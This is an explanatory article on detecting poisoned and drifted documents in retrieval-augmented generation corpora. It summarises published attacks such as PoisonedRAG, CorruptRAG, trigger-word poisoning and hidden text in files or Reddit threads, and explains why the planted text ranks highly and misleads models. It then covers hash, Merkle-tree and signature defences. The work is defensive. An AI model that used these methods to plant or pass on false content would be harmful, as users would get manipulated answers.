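# Detecting poisoned and drifted documents in retrieval-augmented generation corpora: hash verification and embedding-distance monitoring

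## How does a document reach a RAG system's answer, and who can change it on the way?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to a large language model, which uses them to write its answer. Companies use RAG because a model's own knowledge ends with its training data, and because models make things up less often when they have the relevant page. The documents the system can search are its corpus. Anyone who can add or alter a document in the corpus can change the answers without access to the model.

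A poisoned document is one somebody has added or altered on purpose to change what the system answers. A drifted document has moved away from its approved version, or from the rest of the corpus, through ordinary change. Operators can watch for both by checking cryptographically that a document is the one they approved, or by looking for documents with unusual embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent the meaning of text. Researchers have worked far more on attacking the corpus than on guarding it. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 135 works and found that 42 of the 64 attack papers poison the corpus before retrieval, while only 4 of the 56 defence papers work mainly on the corpus's integrity and provenance.

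### From the source to the stored chunk

Suppose a retailer keeps its refund policy in a Word document on an internal site, and a support chatbot uses that document to answer customers. The document contains the sentence "Customers may return goods within 30 days", but someone wants the chatbot to tell customers they have 90 days.

The easiest place to change the policy is at its source. An insider with editing rights can do it, and so can an outsider who has taken over the insider's account or the whole site. If the chatbot also searches the retailer's customer forum, any customer can post a false claim about refunds there without changing the policy. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which describes an attack that much later work builds on, lists similar attackers: Wikipedia editors, owners of malicious websites, and insiders at a company with a private corpus.

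How realistic this is depends on the corpus. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) object that work on RAG poisoning generally assumes the attacker can write to the corpus, which they say is often unrealistic for proprietary or curated collections. Their own attacker appends a short text to a Reddit thread or Wikipedia page that research agents already retrieve often. Those agents search the live web and have no fixed corpus. The objection applies to the refund policy but hardly to the forum.

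Next, a program fetches the file. The steps from here to storage are called ingestion, and in many systems they run continuously. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) describes stores that take in a stream of new text while answering questions, so there may never be a finished corpus for a person to inspect. Its attacker can submit content to the stream or control a source that the operator has already authorised. A document from an authorised source arrives with a valid record of where it came from. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) adds a compromised indexing pipeline as another route in, so an attacker who controls the fetching program could swap the policy in transit while the original on the internal site stays unchanged.

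The program then extracts plain text from the file, and the result can differ from what a person sees on opening it. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, analysed ten widely used extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Li found 19 places in the file formats where at least one extractor takes text that a reader cannot see, and 12 where at least one drops text that a reader can see. Display rules can also cause a mismatch, as in a spreadsheet where a number format makes Excel show 1,000,000 as 1,000 dollars but the extractor returns 1,000,000. Li tested this on chat assistants and coding agents, not on RAG corpora, and the number-format trick misled seven of the eight systems in at least nine trials out of ten.

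PDFs have the same weakness. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) reports that Gemini's web chat behaved as though it read short PDFs as page images and a 120-page PDF as extracted text, so hidden text that had no effect in a short file could reach the model in a long one. Whoever writes the file can exploit extraction before anyone approves it. A reviewer at the retailer could see 30 days in the policy and approve it without noticing that the hidden text gives a different number.

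After extraction, the system cuts the text into chunks, the passages it will embed and retrieve. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the documentation for a commercial service that automates these steps, gives a default of 800 tokens per chunk (a token is a word or part of one), with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbours. A refund policy of 2,000 tokens would become four chunks, and a sentence in the middle would appear in two of them. Changing "30" to "90" in that sentence alters both chunks. Adding a sentence to the opening paragraph shifts every later boundary, so all four chunks change even though the rest of the policy is unchanged. Someone who controls the pipeline could also tamper at this stage, for example by separating an exception from the rule it belongs to.

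### Embeddings, and how the system picks the top k

An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector. Real vectors are long, and their individual numbers have no readable meaning. Google's guide *Embeddings* gives 3,072 numbers as the default for its models. For a simplified example with two numbers, suppose the first measures how much a text is about returning goods and the second how much it is about delivery. The question "How long do I have to send something back?" then gets the vector (1, 0).

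The usual way to compare two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the length of a. For the refund policy at (4, 3), the sum is 4 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 4, the lengths are 5 and 1, and the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine, which is 0.2 here. Doubling the vector to (8, 6) leaves both values the same, because they depend only on direction. The cosine ranges from 1 for vectors in the same direction, through 0 for vectors at a right angle, to −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

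| Chunk | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the question | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Delivery times | (5, 12) | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Parcel tracking | (0, 2) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Planted forum post | (12, 5) | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The system embeds the question, scores every chunk against it and keeps the k chunks with the highest scores. Large databases use a faster approximate search instead of scoring every chunk. With k = 2 and no planted post, the model would get the refund policy and the delivery times. With the post in the corpus, it gets the post and the refund policy, which contradict each other, or only the post if k = 1.

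Retrieval ranks the chunks, so the system takes the best k, however poor they are, unless the operator sets a minimum score. A good match can also score well below 1. In OpenAI's example, the question of when we went to the moon scores 65% similarity with a sentence giving the date of the first lunar landing, 43% with one naming the first man on the moon, and 28% with one about eating a moon cake. The service returns up to 10 results by default, so an attacker doesn't need many poisoned chunks. As *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out, filling more than half of the k places is enough to supply most of the evidence that the model gets.

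A vector database stores the vectors and the chunk texts, and write access to it is more useful to an attacker than access to the policy itself. An attacker with write access could replace the text of a stored chunk, or change its vector so that searches no longer return the true policy, without altering the Word file on the internal site. *TriShieldRAG* notes that vendors design these databases for many tenants and simultaneous writers. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, accordingly calls for fine-grained access control on the database.

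Finally, the system pastes the retrieved chunks into the model's prompt, together with the question and instructions. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) studies tampering by an attacker who can rewrite passages after retrieval but cannot change the embeddings or the index. The attacker could do this through a compromised cache between the database and the prompt, or by editing stored text that the system does not re-embed. In the second case, the old vector still represents the 30-day policy, so retrieval works as before, but the model receives the altered 90-day version. A monitor that checks only stored vectors would not detect the change.

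### Four events that a monitor has to tell apart

| Event | The file | The embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned new document | New, with no approved version to compare | New vectors appear |
| Malicious in-place edit | Its bytes change | That document's vectors move, by a little or a lot |
| Honest update | Its bytes change | That document's vectors move, by a little or a lot |
| Change of embedding model | Stays the same | Every vector changes |

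The entries for the malicious edit and the honest update are identical. If the legal team extends the return period to 90 days in December, the new file may match the attacker's version byte for byte. The two changes differ in who made them and whether anyone with authority approved them, and neither fact is in the text. A poisoned new document is also hard to distinguish, because most new documents are harmless and they produce new vectors too.

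A change of embedding model is harmless but very visible. Google describes the vectors of its two current text models as incompatible, so they cannot be compared with each other, and customers who upgrade must re-embed all their data. A monitor that measured new vectors against a baseline (the trusted set of embeddings for comparison) from the old model would produce meaningless distances. For operators who may put off the full re-embedding, Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, proposes a small learned layer that translates new-model queries into the old vector space, and reports that it keeps 95–99% of the retrieval quality of a full re-embedding. The stored vectors and the queries then come from different models, and anyone who monitors distances has to know which model made which. A new extractor or chunk size can also move vectors across the whole corpus while every source file stays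 the same.

### How researchers score attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions to which the system gives the attacker's answer. If an attacker targets ten questions about refunds and the chatbot answers "90 days" to seven of them, the rate is 70%. Researchers usually count a success when the response contains the attacker's answer as a string. When Zou and colleagues compared this method with human judgement, the two rates never differed by more than eight percentage points.

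Detectors need other measures. Suppose 1,000 documents arrive in a month, 20 of them poisoned, and a detector flags 65.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Recall is the share of poisoned documents that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. So even with a false positive rate of only 5%, the detector sends its reviewer about three harmless documents for every poisoned one.

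Precision also depends on how common poisoned items are, which the operator doesn't know. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* assumes that between 0.1% and 5% of incoming items are poisoned. At the table's recall and false positive rate, precision would be 46% if 5% of items were poisoned and under 2% if 0.1% were. Published precision figures therefore mean little without the share of poisoned items in the test set.

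The counts in the table are for a single threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more poisoned documents but also flags more harmless ones. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random poisoned document above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two poisoned documents score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the poisoned document scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A detector with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at the low false positive rates a busy operator could tolerate.

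Papers on attacks also use the words precision and recall, but often for something else. Zou and colleagues use them to measure how many of the planted texts the system retrieves, so high recall there favors the attacker. A detector's recall does not directly determine how much the attack success rate falls. The four poisoned documents that the detector misses in the table might all concern the refund question, in which case the attack on that question would work as well as before.

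### Two questions to ask of a document

To check that its refund policy is still the document it approved, the retailer needs a record from the time of approval and a way to compare the current document with it. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a guide page on tracking where data comes from, lists document hashing (which reduces a file to a short fingerprint) and digital signatures among the methods. The customer's forum post has no approved version, so the retailer can only check whether it resembles the other documents. That requires a baseline of trusted embeddings and a threshold for how far a document can be from it.

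## What do known poisoning attacks put into the corpus, and how often do they work?

Most published attacks add new texts to the corpus, like the customer's forum post, without changing the approved documents. Whether a monitor can spot these texts depends on how many the attacker plants and where their embeddings lie relative to the questions and the harmless documents.

### Two conditions for a planted text

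PoisonedRAG requires a planted text to meet two conditions, which Zou and colleagues derive from how a RAG system works. Under the retrieval condition, the planted text must be among the k texts whose embeddings are most similar to that of the attacker's chosen question. Under the generation condition, the model must give the attacker's false answer when the planted text is the only text it receives. The reason for the second condition is that a text that can mislead the model by itself will probably also mislead it alongside other texts. In the refund example, the forum post has to rank in the top k for a question about return periods and make the chatbot say 90 days.

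Meeting one condition can get in the way of the other. No text is closer to a question than the question itself, but the question contains no answer. Zou and colleagues compared their attack with simpler ones, each time planting five texts per question in a system that retrieved five passages. These are their results on Natural Questions, a question set with a corpus of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages:

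| Planted text | Share of the five places it took | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Random characters tuned to rank highly | 99% | 1% |
| Text tuned only to force the answer | 0% | 2% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| A plain false passage | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG | 96% | 97% |

The attacks in the first three rows meet at most one condition and almost always fail. In PoisonedRAG, each poisoned text has one part that keeps it close to the question and another that states the false claim.

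Defenders should worry more about the plain false passage, which makes the same kind of false claim with nothing added to raise its rank, than they would from the 69% figure alone. On HotpotQA, a question set with a corpus of 5.2 million Wikipedia passages, such passages took 99% of the places and succeeded on every question, simply because they were about the right subject. A detector that looks for signs of tuning would miss them.

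### Five texts among millions

The attacker in these tests can't read the corpus or query the language model. They know nothing about the embedding model in the black-box version but have its parameters in the white-box version, a realistic assumption when the operator uses a public embedding model, as Nvidia's ChatRTX does by default. For each question, the attacker adds five texts, each containing a false passage of about 30 words.

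With PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO, whose corpus holds 8.8 million web passages. Across all eight models tested, black-box success rates ranged from 88% to 99%, and the paper's headline figure is 90%. White-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the embedding model, succeeded 74% to 99% of the time, so an operator gains little by keeping that model secret.

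The set-up used by Zou and colleagues favors the attacker in several ways. They assume that the planted texts are already in the corpus. The attacker knows the exact wording of each target question, and all the questions have short factual answers. The attacker plants five passages and the system retrieves five, so on Natural Questions an average of 4.8 of the five passages given to the model were planted. The prompt also instructed the model to answer from the passages it was given.

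Zou and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions, and most of the success rates fell. The table shows the black-box attack.

| Test | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set-up | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| User words the question differently | 87% | 93% | 79% |
| Self-RAG | 77% | 87% | 73% |
| CRAG | 78% | 76% | 74% |
| Agent that searches in several steps | 72% | 58% | 52% |
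| Corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages | 95% | 100% | 94% |

Self-RAG and CRAG check how relevant or useful the retrieved passages are before relying on them. They help somewhat, but a relevance check is unlikely to reject the planted texts because they are relevant to the question. The agent runs its own searches and may word them differently from the user, which probably explains part of the drop. The last row shows that a larger corpus gives no protection, because the planted texts only have to outrank the few passages closest to the question.

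Retrieving more passages weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. When the system retrieved 50 passages, about one in ten was planted, yet the attack succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. An attacker who can plant more than five texts succeeds more often.

The attack has almost no effect on questions it does not target. In the black-box setting, 0.3% of 1,000 untargeted questions retrieved a planted text, and no answers changed as a result. An operator who checks a random sample of answers would very likely miss the attack.

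A poisoning attack leaves a small group of texts in the corpus that say the same thing in different words. Their embeddings are all closer to one question than those of most genuine passages about it. Zou and colleagues tried removing exact duplicates by comparing hashes, but the success rates did not change because no two planted texts were identical. They also tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, but a threshold low enough to catch most of the planted texts also flagged a large share of the clean ones.

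All eight models in these tests date from 2023: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2 and three of Vicuna. Newer models may handle conflicting passages differently, so the 90% is a better guide to the danger in 2023 than in 2026. It is less clear that newer models would do better when nearly all the passages they receive give the same false answer.

### One text per question

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that planting five texts per question is unrealistic because it takes effort and makes discovery more likely. They also argue that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that give the correct answer. They had a model count the relevant passages among the top five results for 50 questions from Natural Questions, and most questions had fewer than three. Five planted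 texts are then far more than an attacker needs, and they push almost all genuine passages out of the results.

CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, plants a single text per question. The attacker cannot see the corpus, the embedding model's parameters or the language model, but does know the correct answer. Because one text can't outnumber the accurate ones, it describes the correct answer as out of date and the false one as current, which exploits the tendency of language models to favour recent information. A second version of the attack turns the claim into a coherent passage, so that it can also produce wrong answers to related questions the attacker did not write for. Zhang and colleagues report that CorruptRAG had higher success rates than four earlier attacks on three benchmark datasets, and that its success rate stayed high against four defences.

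Like a PoisonedRAG text, a CorruptRAG text lies close to its target question, because it has to rank in the top few results. But CorruptRAG adds only one text per question, so a detector that searches for groups of suspiciously similar documents has nothing to compare it with. Among three or four genuine passages on the same subject, it may look like one more of them. It differs from them in that it mentions their answer in order to reject it, but an honest correction does the same. If the retailer's legal team extends the return period, for example, the notice may well say that the old 30-day rule no longer applies.

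### Medical corpora and documents that carry anything

The attacks so far plant a false answer to the question. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether a planted document could carry other content, such as a person's private data or a bad treatment recommendation, and still be retrieved for a medical question. They call these attacks universal because the content can be nearly anything, but each planted document still targets one question.

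Xian and colleagues assume an attacker who can add entries to the corpus and query the embedding model, and who sees which documents it retrieves and their embeddings, but who cannot change the model. They tested three corpora: medical textbooks (126,000 documents), the clinical reference StatPearls (301,000), and a random sample of 2 million abstracts from the research database PubMed. They tested each corpus with three embedding models, five question sets and five kinds of planted content, for a total of 225 combinations. An attack succeeded if the planted document was among the top two results. The success rate was 78% in one typical combination. When GPT-4 reworded the questions, so that the attacker no longer had the exact phrasing, the rate was still about 80% in most cases.

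These are retrieval rates, so they are not comparable with PoisonedRAG's 97%. Xian and colleagues measured only the first of the two conditions, retrieval, and not what a model would do with the document.

Their explanation of why the documents rank so high says a good deal about where poisoned embeddings lie. Suppose the question has the embedding f(q), and the attacker joins matching text to unrelated content. If the embedding of the added content is roughly at a right angle to f(q), the embedding of the whole document moves away from f(q) in a direction at a right angle to it:

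f(document) ≈ f(q) + v, where f(q) · v ≈ 0

The inner product of the document and the question is then f(q) · f(q) + f(q) · v. This is about the same as the question's inner product with itself, because the added content hardly moves the embedding in the question's direction. In the earlier two-number example, the question about sending something back had the vector (1, 0). A planted document might move to (1, 0.5). Its inner product with the question stays at 1, and its cosine falls only to 0.89, still above the genuine refund policy's 0.80.

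Xian and colleagues found that the embeddings of documents their systems retrieved before the attack tended to be nearly at right angles to the question's embedding, so a planted document whose embedding stays close to the question's easily outranks them. The planted document's embedding is also nearly at right angles to those of the genuine documents. Planted and genuine embeddings look similar in length, so a check on length alone fails. The detector that Xian and colleagues propose uses the distribution of the clean embeddings instead.

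The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that an attacker can add documents to the corpus. Xian and colleagues call this feasible because PubMed is publicly accessible, but public access only lets people read it. An attacker would still have to get an article indexed there. The assumption fits a hospital database better if many employees can enter records.

Other attackers want a text to be retrieved for many questions. The random characters in the first table come from an attack of this kind, which Zou and colleagues took from earlier work. The texts ranked at the top almost every time but changed at most 3% of the answers because they are meaningless, and anyone who opened one would see at once that something was wrong. In Phantom, described by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the planted text affects questions that contain a chosen trigger word and steers the answers towards biased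 or harmful output. An operator who tests the system with questions that lack the word might see nothing unusual.

### Pages that anyone can edit

All of these experiments start with the poisoned text already in the corpus. To support this assumption, Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech do not assume that an attacker can write to the corpus or that the system will retrieve the poisoned page. They consider write access to private corpora often unrealistic. A curated corpus has sources that the operator knows in advance, and the system usually searches it once per question. A research agent on the open web turns the user's question into a series of searches that the attacker cannot predict, so a page that matches the question perfectly may never come up. The open web also helps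 the attacker, because anyone can write on it and the same pages come up repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. User-generated pages made up 17–23% of the addresses that the agents retrieved, and more than half of those were on Reddit. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that came up for more than one question.

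The attack adds a promotional sentence for an invented product or business to such a page. To avoid polluting the real web, Zhang and colleagues intercepted the search results and added the sentence there, about 13 words at the end of the short snippet the search engine returns. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Because no report mentioned the invented name unless the altered snippet had reached the agent, the overall rate is a product:

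P(mention) = P(snippet reaches the agent) × P(mention, given that it does)

| Agent | Snippet reached the agent | Mention, given that it did | Mention over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text. That range is the middle column of the detailed results, where the share over all runs is 22–37%. The range over all runs is fairer to compare with PoisonedRAG's 97%, and it is much lower. But the tasks differ a lot. In this attack, the attacker alters a single page for a whole topic, doesn't know the questions and only needs the agent to mention a name.

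When the agents read whole Reddit threads, the planted text was at most 4% of what they retrieved, but they still mentioned the invented name in 30–53% of the runs in which they retrieved that text. OmniThink was the hardest to influence in both tests. It keeps only the chunks whose embeddings are closest to each section of the report it is writing, which removes some, but far from all, of the planted text.

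Success also depended on the topic. The three agents mentioned an invented roadside-assistance company in 45–100% of the runs where the text got through, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0–30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect the model is more sceptical of an unknown currency, but they did not test this.

They also tried to detect the attack, with little success. Three detectors based on how predictable a text is separated planted text from genuine Reddit comments with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.68, but the planted text was the more predictable of the two, so a filter for odd text would remove the genuine comments first. Comparing the finished reports didn't help either, because a poisoned report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than two clean reports on the same topic were to each other. Blocking all user-generated sites stops the attack, and on Co-STORM it lowered the average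 quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. However, Zhang and colleagues caution that this score is not very sensitive to where the information comes from, and blocking also removes the honest advice that people read forums for.

Open-web pages are among the hardest to check with a hash or a baseline. A Reddit thread changes with every comment, so a changed hash is normal, and no one has approved any version of the thread. An operator who copies such pages into a corpus can at least save a dated copy and compare later ones with it, but an agent that fetches the page live has no earlier copy to compare.

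The evidence on current commercial systems is indirect. Zhang and colleagues counted citations rather than attack OpenAI's or Google's research agents, because an attack would have meant publishing false content on the real web. Of the sources that Google's Gemini Deep Research cited, 12.1% were user-generated pages. For OpenAI's Deep Research, the figure was 0.4%, or three citations in 176 reports. Earlier work they cite found that 7–30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were on sites that are easy to modify. These figures indicate how much editable material reaches the newer systems, but calculating a success rate would also require the share of planted claims that the models repeat. A low citation rate also doesn't prove that a system is safe, since an agent can use a page without citing it.

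### Cases outside the laboratory

Companies have started trying something similar on real websites. The best-documented case is on r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about self-experimentation. Its moderators say sellers of peptides and hormone replacement therapy have been covertly posting there so that AI chatbots will pick up the posts, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

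In *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, Jacobs reports that the moderators describe something different from the laboratory attacks. Someone starts a discussion on a question that people have strong opinions about, such as whether vitamin D is worth the hype, and brand names then turn up in what looks like ordinary conversation. The accounts have long, normal posting histories, and some belong to real people whom the companies pay or reward. One moderator said that spotting them was largely "pattern recognition" and worried about punishing innocent users. The moderators eventually restricted posts about peptides and hormone therapy to weekly threads. A record of who wrote each post and when would probably not have helped them much, because it would look genuine.

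Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes how Reddit uses AI against such marketing. It adds that, according to Reddit executives and outside studies, the site is among the sources chatbots cite most often. The problem may extend beyond Reddit, since 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that Wikipedia editors have also noticed a flood of promotional content.

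It is unclear how well any of this works. The moderators can see the posts but not how chatbots use them, and their accounts include no measured effect on answers. OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the campaign distorts AI-generated answers. But a machine wrote that summary, and the OECD warns readers not to take the database's contents as its official view. The closest thing to a measurement is a simulation that Zhang and colleagues ran after learning of the moderators' complaints. They took 460 questions adapted from supplement forums and planted a recommendation for a compound that doesn't exist. The recommendation reached Co-STORM in 21.5% of runs, and the final report mentioned it in 10%.

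A retrieval system can give a bad answer without being attacked. In 2024 Google's AI Overviews suggested putting glue in pizza sauce after retrieving an 11-year-old joke from Reddit. The joke had been harmless until the system treated it as advice. Planted text can also remain online for years. One editor of Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history, which went undiscovered for over ten years, until 2022. She was not targeting AI systems, but any corpus copied from the site in those years could have included her articles.

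All of these cases took place on public websites, where moderators, journalists and researchers could see the texts. A company that found a poisoned document in its private corpus would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of reports from private corpora is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen there.

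## What can a hash or a signature prove about a document?

A hash can prove that a document is exactly the one somebody approved, and a signature can also prove whose key signed it, but neither is evidence that the text is true.

### Comparing a document with its approved version

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. The usual choice is SHA-256, defined in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015). Its output is 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits (0–9 and a–f). The same bytes always give the same hash, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. The two texts below, a stock example in introductions to Bitcoin, differ only in their last digit.

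| Text | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| Hello, world!0 | 1312af178c253f84028d480a6adc1e25e81caa44c749ec81976192e2ec934c64 |
| Hello, world!1 | e9afc424b79e4f6ab42d99c81156d3a17228d6e1eef4139be78e948a9332a7d8 |

Changing "30 days" to "90 days" in the refund policy has the same effect. When the legal team approves the policy, the retailer computes its hash and stores it where an attacker cannot overwrite it. Each time the ingestion program fetches the file, it computes the file's hash and compares it with the stored one. If they match, the file is the approved one. If they differ, the program holds the new file for review and the chatbot keeps using the approved copy. The system repeats the comparison shortly before it uses the text, because somebody could alter the stored copy after ingestion.

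Where a hash is stored matters as much as which hash function is used. If the hash is in the same database as the chunks, anyone who can rewrite a chunk can also replace its hash. Storing hashes in a separate system with separate passwords is better, and using an outside witness, such as a timestamping service, is better still. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026), a randomised study of programs written by language models, obtained timestamps for its sealed files from outside services, so readers can check the files without trusting the people who ran the study.

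Unlike an embedding-based detector, this comparison has no threshold to tune. A mismatch always means that the bytes have changed, and it is practically impossible to change them without changing the hash. One of NIST's two requirements for a secure hash algorithm is that finding a message with a given hash is computationally infeasible. An attacker would have to find such a message to replace the approved policy unnoticed. With about 10^77 possible hashes, a search at a trillion guesses per second would take around 10^57 years.

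The other task is to find any two messages with the same hash. This matters when the attacker writes the document, since they could show the reviewer a harmless version and later swap in a poisoned one. Finding such a pair is easier, but still takes about 2^128 attempts, or some 10^19 years at the same speed. Attackers can find such pairs for MD5, an older hash function, so an operator should not use it here. NIST decided in 2023 to revise the standard that defines SHA-256, but the published attacks on SHA-256 work only on versions with fewer rounds of mixing than the real one.

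### File, extracted text or chunk

The retailer also has to decide which bytes to hash. The policy exists as a Word file, as the plain text extracted from it, and as chunks in the database. An attacker can change any of these without changing the earlier ones.

| What the retailer hashes | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source file | Any edit at the source or in transit | Different output from the extractor; a rewritten chunk |
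| Extracted text | Edits that change the text; different output from the extractor | A chunk rewritten after the text was cut up |
| Chunk, just before the model receives it | A chunk rewritten in the database or a cache | A changed vector; a chunk that never comes up |

A hash of the source file gives the most false alarms, because saving a Word document again can change its bytes without changing its text. Hashing the extracted text avoids these, although a new version of the extractor may handle spaces or tables differently and change every hash. Hashing the extracted text also gives the reviewer a reason to read that text as well as the file. If the policy contains hidden text and the reviewer looks only at the Word document, the hash will cover the hidden text along with the rest.

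Chunk hashes show which part of a document has changed. Of the three, only they detect the tampering between retrieval and prompt studied in *In RAG We Trust?*, and only if the system checks them after the last point where an attacker could intervene. However, they also change whenever the chunk boundaries shift.

None of these hashes covers the stored vector, so all of them would still match if an attacker changed it. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) proposes signing the vectors as well.

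### One value for the whole corpus

Checking each document when it is retrieved doesn't reveal that another is missing. If an attacker deletes the refund policy, no mismatch occurs, and the chatbot answers from whatever document ranks next. To detect the deletion, the operator has to check the corpus as a whole.

A Merkle tree makes that possible with a single value. Take the four chunks of the refund policy, with hashes h₁ to h₄. The program joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one value remains, called the root:

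h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Changing "30" to "90" in the second chunk changes h₂, and therefore h₁₂ and the root. Adding or deleting a chunk also changes the root. An operator with a million documents can therefore check all of them against the root, a single 32-byte value stored somewhere secure.

The tree also lets a program check one chunk without reading the others. To check the second chunk, the program needs the trusted root, h₁ and h₃₄. It hashes the chunk, combines the result with h₁, combines that with h₃₄, and compares the outcome with the root. For n items, this takes about log₂ n extra hashes, so checking one document among a million needs 20, or 640 bytes. The formal definition in *PrivaDE* (2025), a paper on data marketplaces, adds each item's position and a label that separates items from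 joined hashes. Otherwise, an attacker might be able to move an item or pass off a pair of joined hashes as a document.

A root for the current corpus also protects against an attacker bringing back an old document. Last year's refund policy would pass a check against a list of every hash ever approved, because the legal team did approve it, but it would fail a check against the current root. But every honest update also changes the root, so somebody has to authorise a new one each time. This is easy to manage for a corpus that changes a few times a month, but for one that takes in text constantly, the approval can easily become automatic.

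### Adding who approved it

The person approving the policy uses a private key to create a digital signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature can accompany the document because the check fails if an attacker changes either one. The operator has to protect the list of public keys it accepts.

Signing the root of a Merkle tree covers everything below it. *MerkleSpeech* (2026) cuts an audio recording into chunks, builds a tree from their SHA-256 hashes, and signs the root together with the recording's identity, the processing settings and details of the issuer. A RAG operator could similarly sign the extractor version and chunk size along with the root. If the chunk hashes changed after a software upgrade, the signed record would show that the settings had changed too, and comparing the source files' hashes would show whether anyone had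 edited a document.

A provenance record states where a document came from, who supplied it, when, and with what hash. The record is of little use if an attacker can edit it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) distinguishes secure provenance, which has a cryptographic signature, from metadata that is easy to manipulate. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with American, British and New Zealand agencies, recommends that organisations sign the original data, that whoever revises it sign the revision, and that a signed, append-only database record the changes. The guidance also recommends signature methods that would withstand a quantum computer, which rules out Ed25519 and ECDSA, the two methods *MerkleSpeech* offers.

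Signatures can be used to distinguish an honest update from an identical malicious edit. If the legal team and an attacker both change the return period to 90 days, only the legal team's version has the team's signature.

The system also has to refuse documents that arrive without a valid signature. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) points out that signed records for media files are infeasible to forge but can be removed or replaced. If the ingestion program treats an unsigned document as unverified but still stores it, an attacker can leave the signature off.

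### Approved, signed and false

In an example from *Witnessd* (2026), Alice signs a document with her private key. The signature shows that she has the key and attests to the content, but she may have had a language model write it. Her signature also doesn't make the content correct. Similarly, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance, signed metadata for media gives context but doesn't let a reader determine whether the content is true.

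If the refund policy already contained the false 90-day figure when the legal team approved it, every later check will confirm that the false policy is unchanged. An insider with a signing key, or a thief who steals it, can also sign a false document on purpose. Requiring two people to sign makes this harder, but two careless reviewers can still miss the same wrong number.

False text can easily get into a document before anyone computes its hash. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen in the Wikipedia snapshots that developers use to train models. English Wikipedia started a new snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could vandalise an article shortly before it was copied. Editors might undo the damage within minutes, but the snapshot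 would keep the false version permanently. A hash of that snapshot would match the vandalised text, so checking a download against it would not reveal the vandalism.

Zou and colleagues cite this study's estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Carlini and colleagues calculated the figure without making any edits, using predicted copying times and how quickly editors had undone earlier edits. They expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker below it. The estimate was higher than for English in 22 of the 35 other languages they examined.

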